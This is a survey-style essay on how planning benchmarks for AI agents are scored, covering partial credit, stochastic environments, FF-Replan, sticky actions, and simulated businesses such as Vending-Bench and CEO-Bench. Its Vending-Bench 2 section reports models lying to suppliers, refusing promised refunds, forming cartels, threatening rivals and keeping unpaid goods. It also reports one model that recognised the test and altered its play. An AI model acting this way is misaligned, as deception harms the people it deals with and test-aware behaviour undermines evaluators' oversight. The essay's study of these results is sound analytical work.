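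A profit target makes a task one of satisfaction, even though it sounds like an open-ended objective. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models a simulated start-up to run for a year with $200,000 in starting capital, and only three consistently ended with more than that. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged $1.27 million. If the benchmark scored only whether the company had grown, that result would count the same as $201,000.

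A target can also change which policy is best. Suppose the owner of the drinks stand can either earn $900 for certain or gamble on a large order, with a 40% chance of earning $2,000 and a 60% chance of earning nothing. The gamble earns $800 on average, so an owner who maximises expected profit turns it down. But if the owner has to reach $1,000, the gamble is better, because it succeeds 40% of the time and the safe plan always fails. If the target is $800, the safe plan is best again because it always succeeds.

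A task with partial credit still has a fixed goal, since the score stops rising once every condition holds. But someone has to choose how to weight the conditions. In DeepPlanning, a trip with two overlapping activities loses 6.25 points of its composite score, while one whose hotel lacks the washing machine the traveller asked for loses 50.

Partial credit can even reverse a ranking. GPT-5.2 has a higher composite travel score than Claude Opus 4.6 (85.8 against 83.2) but produced far fewer flawless trips. A flawless trip scores 100, so GPT-5.2's failed trips must have averaged about 78 and Claude's about 56. Claude is the better choice for someone who books whatever the agent proposes, but the choice is less clear for someone who checks and repairs each plan first. The ranking also reverses in HeroBench, where o4-mini succeeded slightly more often than GPT-4.1 (35.0% against 31.7%) but had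 a much lower progress score (56.1 against 73.7).

NetHack, the dungeon game that Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues call an exception, can be either kind of task, depending on how it is scored. It is a satisfaction task if only victory counts, because the player wins by fetching an amulet from a dungeon more than 50 levels deep and escaping with it. The points total has no fixed target, and a player can raise it by killing weak monsters near the surface without getting any closer to winning.

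BALROG, a set of games for testing language models, scores a NetHack game by how often human players went on to win from the same stage, defined by the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level reached. This gives partial credit towards the fixed goal. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that the best previously published score was 20.6%, by GPT-6 Astra. They gave GPT-5.6 a complete log of its own play that it could search with code, and its best first game scored 25.7%. When it played the same dungeon five times and kept the log between games, its best game scored 40.8%.

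These scores are the best from many games. The highest score in a series of five games averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. A score of 40.8% also doesn't mean that the agent had a 40.8% chance of winning, because people who get that far have usually prepared for it, whereas an agent can rush down to the same level badly equipped and about to die.

A fixed goal may also come with a quantity to minimise. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, scores an agent by comparing the number of actions it uses with a human baseline. This is optimal planning in the classical sense. Two solutions can score differently, but there is a shortest possible solution, which limits how far an agent can improve.

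A benchmark can also set an optimisation problem but score the result as pass or fail. In DeepPlanning's shopping tasks, the agent has to find the cheapest cart. Zhang and colleagues know the answer, so they can score the result this way, and a cart that costs one yuan too much fails just as an empty one does. The agent doesn't know the lowest possible price, so it can't tell when to stop looking, and its search is no easier than it would be if the score were the price.

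### What pass rates hide and what they exaggerate

*COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that pass rates do not show how good plans are. In its 281 tasks, the agent plans trips to American national parks in conversation with a simulated user. The user has firm requirements and also wants to optimise something, such as the price or the number of wish-list items included. Each trip consists of a hotel and, in some tasks, a flight and a hiking permit, so a program can check every combination, discard those that break a requirement and rank the rest.

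The models met all the requirements in 70% to 90% of tasks, but their plans ranked in the top 5% or 10% of valid plans in only 20% to 60% of tasks. The users had explicitly asked for the cheapest option or the most features, so the models were satisficing, Simon's term for settling for a good-enough option, when the task called for optimisation. They mostly stopped searching too soon and seldom misused the tools. Models that looked at more offers found better plans. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could write code to search the offers, the share of its plans in the top 10% rose from 57% to 66%.

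This gap shows that a valid plan is often a mediocre one. It is weaker evidence that pass rates understate the differences between agents, because showing that would require agents with similar pass rates but plans of very different quality. The two trips to Nanjing show that the argument is sound in principle, and it matters more as models improve, because once two agents pass nearly every task, they can be distinguished only by the quality of their plans.

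Pass rates tend to exaggerate differences among agents that still fail often. If a plan has to pass $n$ independent checks and the agent passes each with probability $q$, the plan passes with probability $q^n$. With 21 checks, raising $q$ from 95% to 98% raises the pass rate from 34% to 65%. Real errors are not independent, but the results of Paul and colleagues follow this pattern. The new harness raised GPT-5.4-mini's composite score on travel by 11 points and its case accuracy by 39.

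The same pass mark did not reflect an improvement in a much weaker model, Mistral Medium 3.5. Paul and colleagues' method raised its composite score from 32 to 42, but its case accuracy stayed at 1.6%. *Polished but Unresolved* (2026) reports a similar result on TravelPlanner, where a new method improved every partial measure but left the strict final score unchanged. A pass rate is most sensitive to progress when agents score close to the pass mark, and it can miss real progress well below or above it.

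Defenders of fixed goals can reply that a pass is easy to interpret. A trip plan that passes has no overlapping activities and stays within budget, whereas a total of $1.27 million is hard to judge without knowing what a competent person would have earned. An agent can also increase a running total in ways the designers would never have accepted, such as deceiving customers, although a pass-or-fail test likewise misses any misconduct that its conditions don't cover. A pass-or-fail test can still separate models if it is hard enough. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), which tests planning with a very large collection of tools, GPT-5.4 scored 51.9% and GPT-5.4-mini 3.1%.

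The claim that fixed goals allow exact checking is less convincing, because a program can add up money as exactly as it can compare two carts, and a yes-or-no test gives wrong results when its answer key is wrong. In March 2026, Qwen revised several of DeepPlanning's shopping tasks and corrected wrong answers in others, without stating how many. GPT-5.2's case accuracy on shopping rose from 54.2% to 61.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's without reasoning rose from 10.6% to 38.0%, while GPT-5's fell slightly. The paper also gives two different shopping scores for Gemini 3 Flash, 51.7% in the results table and 60.0% in the discussion. In the travel tasks, a language model converts each itinerary into a standard format before the checks begin, and a mistake in the conversion could cause a correct plan to fail.

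Qin and colleagues' method keeps the clear meaning of a pass and also measures quality, but by a plan's rank rather than its value. If cheap offers are rare, a plan can be in the top 10% and still cost twice as much as the cheapest. The method also requires listing every possible plan, which is feasible for combinations of a hotel, a flight and a permit, but not for a hundred days of decisions in a business whose customers arrive at random.

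## Deterministic and stochastic environments

In a stochastic environment, unlike in a deterministic one, an agent can choose well and still get a poor result. Fights in HeroBench are deterministic, while sales at the drinks stand and in MAPs parks are stochastic.

Chance makes only some tasks harder. In some stochastic environments, an agent that ignores probabilities can do almost as well as one that accounts for them, but in others it makes a mistake on its first move.

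### Kinds of uncertainty

Suppose the owner of the drinks stand expects to sell 40 bottles and sells 20. If the number of customers varies from day to day around a fixed pattern, the bad day was chance, and nothing the owner could have looked up that morning would have predicted it. If a street festival was drawing people elsewhere, the surprise came from partial observability, because the cause already existed that morning and the owner could have found out about it by asking around.

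If the neighbourhood lost interest in cold drinks in July, the probabilities themselves changed, from $P$ to some new $P'$. The environment is then non-stationary, and the sales records from June are misleading. A pattern that depends only on the date does not make the environment non-stationary, as long as the state includes the date. Benchmarks can combine randomness and non-stationarity, as CEO-Bench does in its simulated market.

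The sales might also have fallen because a rival across the road cut its prices. If the rival chooses action $b$ with a fixed probability $\rho(b \mid s)$, the owner can treat it as part of the environment:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \rho(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b).$$

This no longer works if the rival learns, because $\rho$ then changes in response to the owner's actions. Guests in MAPs follow fixed rules, so they are part of the environment. Their hunger and thirst are hidden from the player and their choice of shop is random, so the park is both partially observable and stochastic.

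A language model adds randomness of its own. Given the same prompt twice, it may order 20 bottles the first time and 60 the second, so its scores can vary even in a deterministic environment. To find the source of the variation, a researcher can replay one run's recorded actions several times. If the score is always the same, the variation came from the model.

Uncertainty about the starting state is different from uncertainty about the effects of actions. An agent that doesn't know its starting state can face a great deal of uncertainty even in a deterministic environment. *Probabilistic Planning via Heuristic Forward Search and Weighted Model Counting* (Domshlak and Hoffmann, 2007) presents a planner that handles both kinds of uncertainty for an agent that can't observe anything while carrying out its plan.

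Simulations blur this distinction, because a random-number generator is a deterministic program. If the state included the generator's internal numbers, every simulated benchmark would be deterministic. The agent can't see those numbers, so the draws are effectively random to it until it plays the same seed again. An agent that replays one NetHack dungeon and keeps its notes, as GPT-5.6 did in the PRO-LONG experiments, already knows some of what was random the first time.

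### When a list of actions is enough

In a deterministic environment with a known starting state, a fixed list of actions can do as well as any policy. One can run the best policy once, write down what it did and replay the list, and every step will have the same result. HeroBench can therefore ask for the whole plan in advance without putting a perfect planner at a disadvantage. With chance involved, a list can at best match a policy that reacts to what happens:

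$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\big] \;\le\; \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\big].$$

Engineers call a fixed list of actions open-loop control and a reactive policy closed-loop control. The two can still be equally good in a stochastic environment. For example, suppose a bottle at the drinks stand costs \$1 and sells for \$4, unsold bottles are worthless the next day, and 20, 40 or 60 customers come with equal probability.

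| Bottles ordered | Profit with 20 customers | With 40 | With 60 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | \$60 | \$60 | \$60 | \$60.00 |
| 40 | \$40 | \$120 | \$120 | \$93.33 |
| 60 | \$20 | \$100 | \$180 | \$100.00 |

An owner who orders 40 bottles to match average demand expects to make \$120 a day but actually averages \$93.33, because unsold bottles lose money on slow days and busy days bring in nothing extra once the bottles sell out. Ordering 60 bottles earns \$100 a day on average. An extra bottle costs \$1 and sells for \$4, so it is worth buying whenever its chance of selling is above one in four. The last 20 bottles meet that condition because they sell when 60 customers come, which happens one day in three.

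At a price of \$2.50, a bottle is worth ordering only if it has at least a 40% chance of selling, and the best order falls to 40 bottles. The owner who plans for average demand then orders the right number but still forecasts too much profit (\$60 instead of \$43.33). Chance can therefore make an agent's predictions wrong without changing what it should do.

The owner also has no reason to react to anything, because the best policy is a fixed list: order 60 bottles every day. Reacting becomes useful if leftover bottles keep overnight. Suppose they do, the season lasts two days, and the price is \$4 again.

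| Strategy | Reacts to leftover stock | Uses the odds | Average profit over two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 60, then refill to 60 | yes | yes | \$220.00 |
| Order 60, then 40 regardless | no | yes | \$211.11 |
| Order 40, then 40 regardless | no | no | \$195.56 |
| Order 40, then refill to 40 | yes | no | \$193.33 |

An owner buys 100 bottles on average with either the best reactive strategy or the best fixed list, but the reactive owner buys more of them after busy days, when the cooler is empty. Ignoring the odds is worse than failing to react. An owner who refills to 40 even does slightly worse than one who always orders 40, because 40 is too few and the second owner's leftovers happen to make up for it.

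### A competition winner that ignored the odds

FF-Replan, a planner that reacted to events but ignored their probabilities, won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004. Most of its competitors used the probabilities. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) explains the planner's success.

In the competition, a server sent each planner a starting state and a goal, then returned the resulting state after each action. Planners had up to thirty attempts at each problem, and the main score was the share of attempts that reached the goal. FF-Replan first made the problem deterministic by keeping only the most likely outcome of each action. It passed this version to FF, a fast classical planner, and followed the resulting plan until it reached an unexpected state, then made a new plan from there.

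Planning with only the likeliest outcome of each action worked well on a version of Blocksworld in which the robot arm sometimes drops a block on the table, because the planner only has to pick the block up again. It failed all thirty attempts at a travel problem where each journey needs a "complete" action that rarely succeeds and has to be repeated. With only the likeliest outcomes kept, that action never succeeds, so the planner found no plan that reached the goal. Yoon and colleagues' later version, which treats every possible outcome as a separate action that the planner may choose, succeeded in all thirty.

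Both versions did poorly on problems where an action could make the goal unreachable. In one problem, a car can take a route with spare tyres along the way or a route without any, and a flat tyre with no spare ends the attempt. Each version reached the goal in 7 of 30 attempts, while one competitor reached it every time. In another problem, putting down a block can set off an explosion that destroys the table. The two versions succeeded 3 and 5 times, though no other planner succeeded at all.

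FF-Replan didn't enter the 2006 competition, but Yoon and colleagues ran the later version on the competition's problems and beat the official winner's success rate in eight of nine domains. They thought most of the problems didn't test the difficulties that chance can create, so they didn't conclude that probabilities are unimportant. They suggested that future organisers run a replanner on their problems to check that it does badly on some of them. Success rates also don't measure wasted actions. In the 2006 Blocksworld, FF-Replan needed about 73 actions per successful attempt, while a planner that solved every problem averaged 37.

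### Probabilistically interesting problems

In *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, Little and Thiebaux (2007) call a problem "probabilistically interesting" if a planner that makes it deterministic will lose information it needs and do worse than one that uses the probabilities. According to a summary in the blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), such a problem has more than one path to the goal, and the agent's choices affect which path it ends up on. It also has a dead end, a state from which the agent can't reach the goal, and the agent can make this dead end less likely by choosing a different action. Either action must still be able to lead to the goal. Blocksworld with a clumsy arm doesn't qualify because it has no dead ends.

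Their simplest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the person calls for help, someone is certain to put the ladder back. Climbing down without it is quicker but carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A planner that considers only the most likely outcome of each action treats climbing down as safe, and so does one that assumes it can choose the outcome. Both planners therefore select the shorter path, which kills the person in 40% of attempts, and replanning can't help after the fall.

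Giving each outcome a cost of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is its probability, fixes the planner in this case. Calling for help then costs 0 and a safe climb costs $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$, so the planner calls for help. However, this method ignores what happens after a failure. Suppose the alternative to climbing were a rope throw that works half the time and can be repeated until it does. A successful throw would cost $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$, so the planner would again choose the climb, which is fatal if it fails.

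These conditions are too narrow for an open-ended objective because they concern only the chance of reaching a goal. The drinks stand has no dead end, yet planning for average demand loses \$6.67 a day. When the score is a running total, planning for the average lowers it if errors in one direction do more damage than errors in the other. Bankruptcy can add a dead end, and a simulated business can easily have both problems.

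### Sticky actions

The Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games, was for years a standard test for learning programs. The console had no source of randomness, so every game started in the same state and the same joystick movements always produced the same result. An agent could therefore score well on some games by repeating a fixed sequence of movements, without reacting to what happened on the screen.

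*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) uses a deliberately crude program called the Brute to demonstrate the problem with deterministic environments. The Brute records every sequence of moves it has tried, repeats the best one so far and occasionally makes a random change. It learns nothing general about how to respond to the screen, yet in an earlier comparison it outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

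To defeat such memorised sequences, Machado and colleagues introduced "sticky actions". At each time step, the environment ignores the agent's new action $a$ with probability $\varsigma$ and repeats the previous one:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma,\\ a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma.\end{cases}$$

In the experiment, $\varsigma$ was 0.25, so a memorised sequence that changes action ten times had only a $0.75^{10} \approx 5.6\%$ chance of making every change on time. An agent that watches the screen can correct for a late move. The experiment compared the Brute with DQN, a neural network that learns to play from the screen, after 50 million frames of play.

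| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute scored about twice as high as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. Adding sticky actions cut the Brute's score by about 96% on Asterix and 90% on Space Invaders, but hardly changed DQN's scores.

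Random starting positions are a weaker remedy. Other researchers had made the agent wait a random number of steps before playing, or started it from points in a person's game. Machado and colleagues object that the game is still deterministic after the start, and that programs like the Brute still do well. The same objection applies to a language-model benchmark that generates its maps at random but is deterministic afterwards, if agents can attempt the same map repeatedly.

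Machado and colleagues made sticky actions mild so that the difficulty would stay the same for agents that don't rely on memorisation. Sticky actions test whether an agent reacts, but they barely test whether it can weigh a likely gain against an unlikely disaster.

### A test for whether chance matters

FF-Replan and the Brute suggest a test for any stochastic benchmark. A researcher would run a reactive agent on many seeds, record its actions and replay them on new seeds. The drop in average score estimates the value of reacting. The researcher would also run a planner that replans every turn, once with the true probabilities and once with every random outcome replaced by its average. The difference between those scores is the value of knowing the odds. If both values are close to zero, the designers could fix the random draws permanently and the benchmark would measure much the same abilities.

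The rooftop example would fail the replay half of this test, because the fixed plan "call for help, climb down the ladder" works every time. But a planner that ignored the odds would lose 40 percentage points. In Atari games with sticky actions, replaying a fixed sequence does very badly, while a planner that assumed its moves always worked would probably do adequately, since most moves do work and it could correct for the rest.

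The replays need new seeds, because replaying the list on the old seed would produce the same customers as before. The researcher should also replay typical games as well as the best one, since luck probably contributed to the best score. A small drop in score may only mean that the agent is too weak to use what it sees. When an average is meaningless (a car can't have a tenth of a flat tyre, for example), the researcher has to use the most likely outcome instead, as FF-Replan did.

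### Replays and look-ahead in MAPs

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues did part of this test for MAPs. They replayed recorded games ten times with the same actions and calculated the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for revenue, cash and park value. They also reset the game to the same day repeatedly to measure how much a single day can vary.

Of the three measures, revenue varied most and park value least. All three varied less as the game went on, because random differences between guests average out as the number of guests grows. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues take the low variation in park value as evidence that the score can reliably detect differences in performance.

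The replays probably understate the effect of chance. The researchers discarded any replay in which early bad luck made a later action invalid, presumably in most cases because the park could no longer afford a ride. A player who could react would have bought something cheaper or waited a day, so the discarded replays are the ones where reacting would have helped most. The remaining replays also have similar scores partly because the score includes 66% of what the buildings cost, which is the same for replays that build the same rides.

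Even so, guests probably don't explain most of the spread in the models' scores. In three easy games on one board, GPT-5 averaged \$38,655 with a standard deviation of \$64,599, so one game must have ended at around \$113,000 and the others at little more than \$1,000 each. Differences that large probably come from the model's choices, though a slow first week may have led to some of them.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested how well agents can plan under uncertainty by giving GPT-5 Nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, a simulator to look ahead with. On each turn, the model played out five possible four-day futures, and the harness took the first action of the best one. The simulator was either a perfect copy of the game or WALL-E, in which a language model predicts the next state using rules learned from earlier play.

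| Difficulty and simulator | Share of human figure | Time per game | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, none | 0.29% | 22 minutes | \$0.13 |
| Easy, learned | 0.06% | 7.6 hours | \$7.22 |
| Easy, perfect | 0.96% | 3.0 hours | \$3.78 |
| Medium, none | 0.44% | 42 minutes | \$0.27 |
| Medium, perfect | 1.60% | 6.3 hours | \$8.09 |

With the perfect simulator, GPT-5 Nano did better on medium than Claude Sonnet 4.5 without one (1.06%), at a lower cost per game. With the learned simulator, GPT-5 Nano did worse than with no simulator. Looking ahead therefore helps only if the predictions are accurate enough.

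The experiment doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from chance, because a perfect simulator would also help in a deterministic game. Besides the odds, it reveals wrong prices, wasted purchases and badly placed rides. On medium, the average result rose from \$4,367 to \$93,305 on the board divided by islands but only about doubled on the other two. A simulator would expose an unreachable ride, like those GPT-5 built there, within a day. Isolating the value of knowing the odds would require a third simulator, with average guests but correct in every other way.

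Picking the best of the five futures also makes poor use of a random simulator, because each future is a single draw and the best one may only be the luckiest. On the exploding blocks, Yoon and colleagues instead simulated each possible action several times and averaged the results, which clearly improved on plain FF-Replan. It also matters whether the perfect copy shares the real game's random draws, because if it does, the agent sees its actual future rather than just a possible one.

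After practising in MAPs, GPT-5 got the ordering problem partly right. It correctly noted that it should overstock the free drinks, and it advised ordering food close to observed demand to avoid waste. The food advice was sensible for a shop with 200 items in stock and sales of 50 to 61. But each item cost \$4 and sold for \$18, so an extra one pays for itself if it has at least a 22% chance of selling. The shop should therefore order towards the top of the range of demand and accept some waste on most days.

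### Events on a schedule

SentinelBench is a deterministic environment, although its events can look random to the agent because their schedule is hidden. Maldaner and colleagues scripted every event in advance, to happen whether or not the agent acts. When they built each task, they drew the time of its decisive event at random and then fixed it, so repeating the clicks from a successful run at the same moments should succeed again.

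An agent can pass many of the tasks without checking whether the event has happened. In 38 of the 100 tasks, it only has to report that something has happened, and any report after the event counts as a success. The event is equally likely to happen at any moment between 10 and 600 seconds, so a program that always waited 570 seconds and then reported success would pass about 95% of these tasks. GPT-5.4 passed slightly fewer (92%) with the better of its two waiting tools.

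Maldaner and colleagues anticipated this trick and added 20 tasks in which the event never happens and the agent must keep watching until the end. The blind program would fail all of them, along with the 42 tasks that require some action on the site, and would score about 36% overall. GPT-5.4 scored 75% with the tool that watches for changes and 68% with the one that sleeps for a set time. The program would also react more slowly, reporting 280 seconds late on average, compared with 81 seconds for GPT-5.4 with the watching tool.

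GPT-5.4 stopped too early more often when it used the sleeping tool. It passed 70% of the tasks in which nothing happens, compared with 95% using the watching tool, because it sometimes reported that it had found nothing yet and ended the task. On the tasks stretched to 40 minutes, its overall success rate fell to 56% with the sleeping tool, mostly because it stopped before the event. With the watching tool, it passed 69%.

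An agent that checks every $\delta$ seconds notices an event $\delta/2$ seconds late on average and needs about $T/\delta$ checks to cover a wait of $T$ seconds. Agents with the sleeping tool often slept for only five or ten seconds, or not at all, so sleep can explain only a little of GPT-5.4's median reaction time of 42 seconds. Sleeping for a minute at a time would have added less than half a minute to the average delay and avoided most of the checks.

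A better agent would vary the interval, checking often when an event is likely and seldom when it isn't. On a real chat service, for example, an agent that learned that a colleague posts mostly in the mornings would save money. SentinelBench can't reward this, because the decisive events are equally likely at any time and a language model chose the timing of the others. Maldaner and colleagues acknowledge that artificial timing would interfere with an agent that tries to anticipate updates, and suggest sampling realistic timings from real online systems.

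## Simulated businesses scored by money

A simulated business combines an open-ended objective, a bank balance, with uncertainty about what customers will do. Each day the balance changes by

$$B_{t+1} = B_t + \text{income}_t - \text{costs}_t,$$

and the agent's score is usually the balance on the last day. A purchase therefore pays off only if the income from it arrives in time, as with the late roller coaster in MAPs. An agent that runs out of money can't continue.

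Maximising the average result is an odd goal when a business can go bankrupt. Suppose an owner with \$1,000 can stake everything, five times in a row, on a 60% chance of doubling the money. Each bet raises the expected balance by 20%, so an owner who cares only about the expected balance takes all five, which brings it to about \$2,490. But the chance of winning all five is only 8%, and in every other case the owner ends with nothing. A researcher who ran an agent that bet this way three times would probably record three bankruptcies, and occasionally a balance of \$32,000. Some of the benchmark results below are similarly uneven.

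### A price change and its consequences

Simulators differ in how long the effects of a decision last, and a change of price is a good way to see this.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) uses a simple model of demand for a simulated vending machine. GPT-4o gives each product a reference price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity, which sets how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of −2, a drink with a reference price of \$2.00 loses 20% of its normal sales if the agent charges \$2.20. The simulator then adjusts sales for the weekday, month, weather and product variety, adds random noise, and caps the result at the number of items in the machine.

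After changing a price, the agent sees the sales the next morning. If the change was a mistake, it can restore the old price and lose only a day's profit, because yesterday's price doesn't affect today's demand. Planning ahead matters mainly for supply, because the agent has to find a wholesaler, wait overnight for a reply, order, wait several days for delivery and then have someone fill the machine.

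*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a software company in which a price change takes much longer to have its full effect. Suppose the company has 1,000 subscribers who pay \$25 a month, and the agent raises the price to \$30. Little changes that day, because subscribers pay every thirty days and only about 33 of them are due.

When a subscription comes up for renewal, the simulator compares the quality $Q$ the customer experiences with the lowest quality they would accept at the new price, $Q^{\text{req}}(C)$. This minimum rises with the price $C$, along a curve that differs between customers. Customers cancel if no plan meets their minimum, and switch if another plan exceeds it by more than their current plan does. If 150 of the 1,000 cancel over the month, monthly income is 850 × \$30 = \$25,500. That is \$500 more than before, so the price increase seems to have worked.

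The customers who stay are less satisfied, though. The simulator measures each day's satisfaction as the surplus $Q - Q^{\text{req}}(C)$ and blends it into a running average:

$$S_t = \lambda S_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\big(Q_t - Q^{\text{req}}(C_t)\big).$$

The closer $\lambda$ is to 1, the longer a customer's earlier experience counts. Customers whose satisfaction falls below a neutral level damage the company's reputation a little every day. Each cancellation damages it further, especially if the customer was very unhappy, and some of the damage spreads to related groups of customers.

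Reputation $R$ in turn multiplies the expected number of new prospects:

$$\mathbb{E}[n] = R \cdot m \cdot (\text{advertising} + \text{referrals}),$$

where $m$ stands for everything else, such as the season, the economy and how much of the market the company already has. If reputation drops by 10%, the same advertising brings in 10% fewer prospects, and 15% of those who would have joined at \$25 now refuse to pay \$30. Even if subscribers stay as long as they did before, monthly income will eventually settle about 8% below its original level.

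The agent can't see satisfaction or anyone's minimum quality. It has to detect the damage from the number of arrivals, which the simulator draws from a Poisson distribution, the standard model for random counts. If the average fell from 20 a day to 18, the agent would need about 38 days of data from before the change and 38 from after for the difference to reach twice its standard error. By then a competitor may have launched a better product, or the economy may have worsened, so the agent couldn't be sure that its price caused the drop.

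The agent could run an experiment instead. The tools allow discounts for a single group of customers, so the agent could raise the price for everyone, give one group a discount that cancels the increase, and compare that group with the others. The comparison would be imperfect because reputation spreads between groups, but it would rule out the economy as an explanation.

### Vending-Bench and its early breakdowns

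Backlund and Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, released Vending-Bench in February 2025 to test whether models could keep up a long series of easy tasks. The agent started with \$500 and paid \$2 a day for its vending machine. It researched products on the web and emailed wholesalers. GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies using information about real companies. A second agent did the physical work, such as stocking the machine and collecting the cash.

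A run ended after 2,000 messages, or once the agent had failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The model received only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes in three kinds of storage. The agent's score was its net worth, including unsold stock valued at the wholesale price.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged \$2,218 over five runs, and o3-mini averaged \$907. The only human participant, who played for five hours without preparation, reached \$844. Four of the nine models ended, on average, with less than their starting \$500.

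The averages don't show how unreliable even the best models were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, and in one run it sold nothing. In the run with its highest net worth, it kept ordering new goods when it could have restocked the machine from its storeroom, so much of that net worth was unsold stock. Of the ten runs by the two leading models, only one finished with more than \$500 in cash.

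The shortest Sonnet run, of about 18 simulated days, is the best known. The agent treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so its attempts to stock the machine failed. It also got the rules wrong, treating ten days without sales as enough to end the simulation. It sent urgent emails to nonexistent executives, then announced that it was closing the business. When the simulation kept charging the \$2 fee, the agent tried to contact the FBI.

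A single false belief about a delivery started this breakdown, and the agent could have corrected it by checking the storeroom. Backlund and Petersson found no clear relation between when the breakdowns happened and when the model's memory filled up, so forgetting probably wasn't the main cause. All the models eventually stopped selling. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its last sale 82% of the way through a run, and Gemini 2.0 Pro made its last sale 16% of the way through.

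### Vending-Bench 2

These failures are weak evidence about current models. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which describes the successor benchmark, the best models now work at a steady rate for the whole simulated year.

The agent still starts with \$500 and pays \$2 a day, but a run now lasts a full year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages, unless the agent goes bankrupt. The simulation is also harder. Some suppliers quote absurd prices, or advertise one thing and try to sell another, and even the honest ones bargain. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand expensive refunds at any time. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders to help it handle these problems.

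The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year. Unsold drinks raised the score in the original version but now add nothing to it, so a good agent has to run down its stock in December.

Andon Labs' leaderboard of September 23, 2026 had GPT-6 Astra in first place with \$15,514.70. A day later, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models. Together they give this top ten, with averages over five or six runs:

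| Model | Average final balance | Margin on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | \$15,515 | ± \$1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | \$14,428 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | \$11,182 | ± \$2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | \$10,937 | ± \$1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | \$10,537 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | \$9,619 | ± \$1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | \$9,235 | – |
| Grok 4.6 | \$9,047 | ± \$1,604 |
| GLM-5.2 | \$8,314 | ± \$1,084 |
| GLM-5.3 | \$8,164 | ± \$787 |

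The two GPT-6 models are well ahead of the rest, but the order further down is uncertain. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 differ by \$245, much less than the margin of error on either score. Newer models don't always do better, as Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and GLM-5.3 earned slightly less than GLM-5.2.

Scores have risen quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 held the record with \$8,017, ahead of Gemini 3 with \$5,478 and GPT-5.2 with \$3,591, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. GPT-6 Astra has since almost doubled that record, but its score is about a quarter of the \$63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a good player could earn.

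Besides working steadily, the top models get their goods cheaply by haggling or looking for better suppliers. Some of them also cheat. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, then didn't pay it, reasoning that "every dollar matters". When Claude Opus 5 took the record in July 2026, Andon Labs wrote that it "lies, forms illegal cartels, threatens rivals, and refuses to pay refunds", as quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day*. The cartels occur in a version of the game with several competing machines. In September, Opus 5.5 invented price histories to bargain with, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of not telling suppliers when they had sent an order twice.

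The agent is told it will be judged "solely" on its bank balance, and the score doesn't penalise dishonesty. A high score can therefore come from good management, cheating, or both. Cheating alone doesn't explain the ranking, since Opus 5.5 deceived its suppliers and still came seventh.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also lower its score. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only twelfth in November, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model recognised the test and recalled from the published paper that every product has an elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible set-up and customers' complaints as test questions. It bargained weakly and placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

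Fable 5.2 was right about much of this, because the designers did write the dishonest suppliers and the refund demands into the game, but it used that knowledge badly. Knowing that each drink has an elasticity isn't the same as knowing the elasticity's value, and the money counted the same whether or not the suppliers were real.

### CEO-Bench

In CEO-Bench, the agent runs NovaMind, a fictional subscription-software company, for 500 simulated days. The company starts with \$1 million and no customers, and the simulation ends early if its cash falls below zero. The agent has 34 tools, which cover prices, advertising, research, server capacity, customer support, negotiations with large customers and posts on a simulated social network. It writes Python programs to call these tools, and it can search a company database of 19 tables.

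Each round covers one simulated week, so the 500 days amount to about 72 rounds. The agent can take as many actions as it likes in a round before moving on to the next. At the start of each round, the harness compacts the context severely, deleting the whole history except for the instructions and a memory file that the agent maintains. The agent can still look up old prices and sales in the database, but it permanently loses its plans and the reasons for its earlier decisions unless it has written them down.

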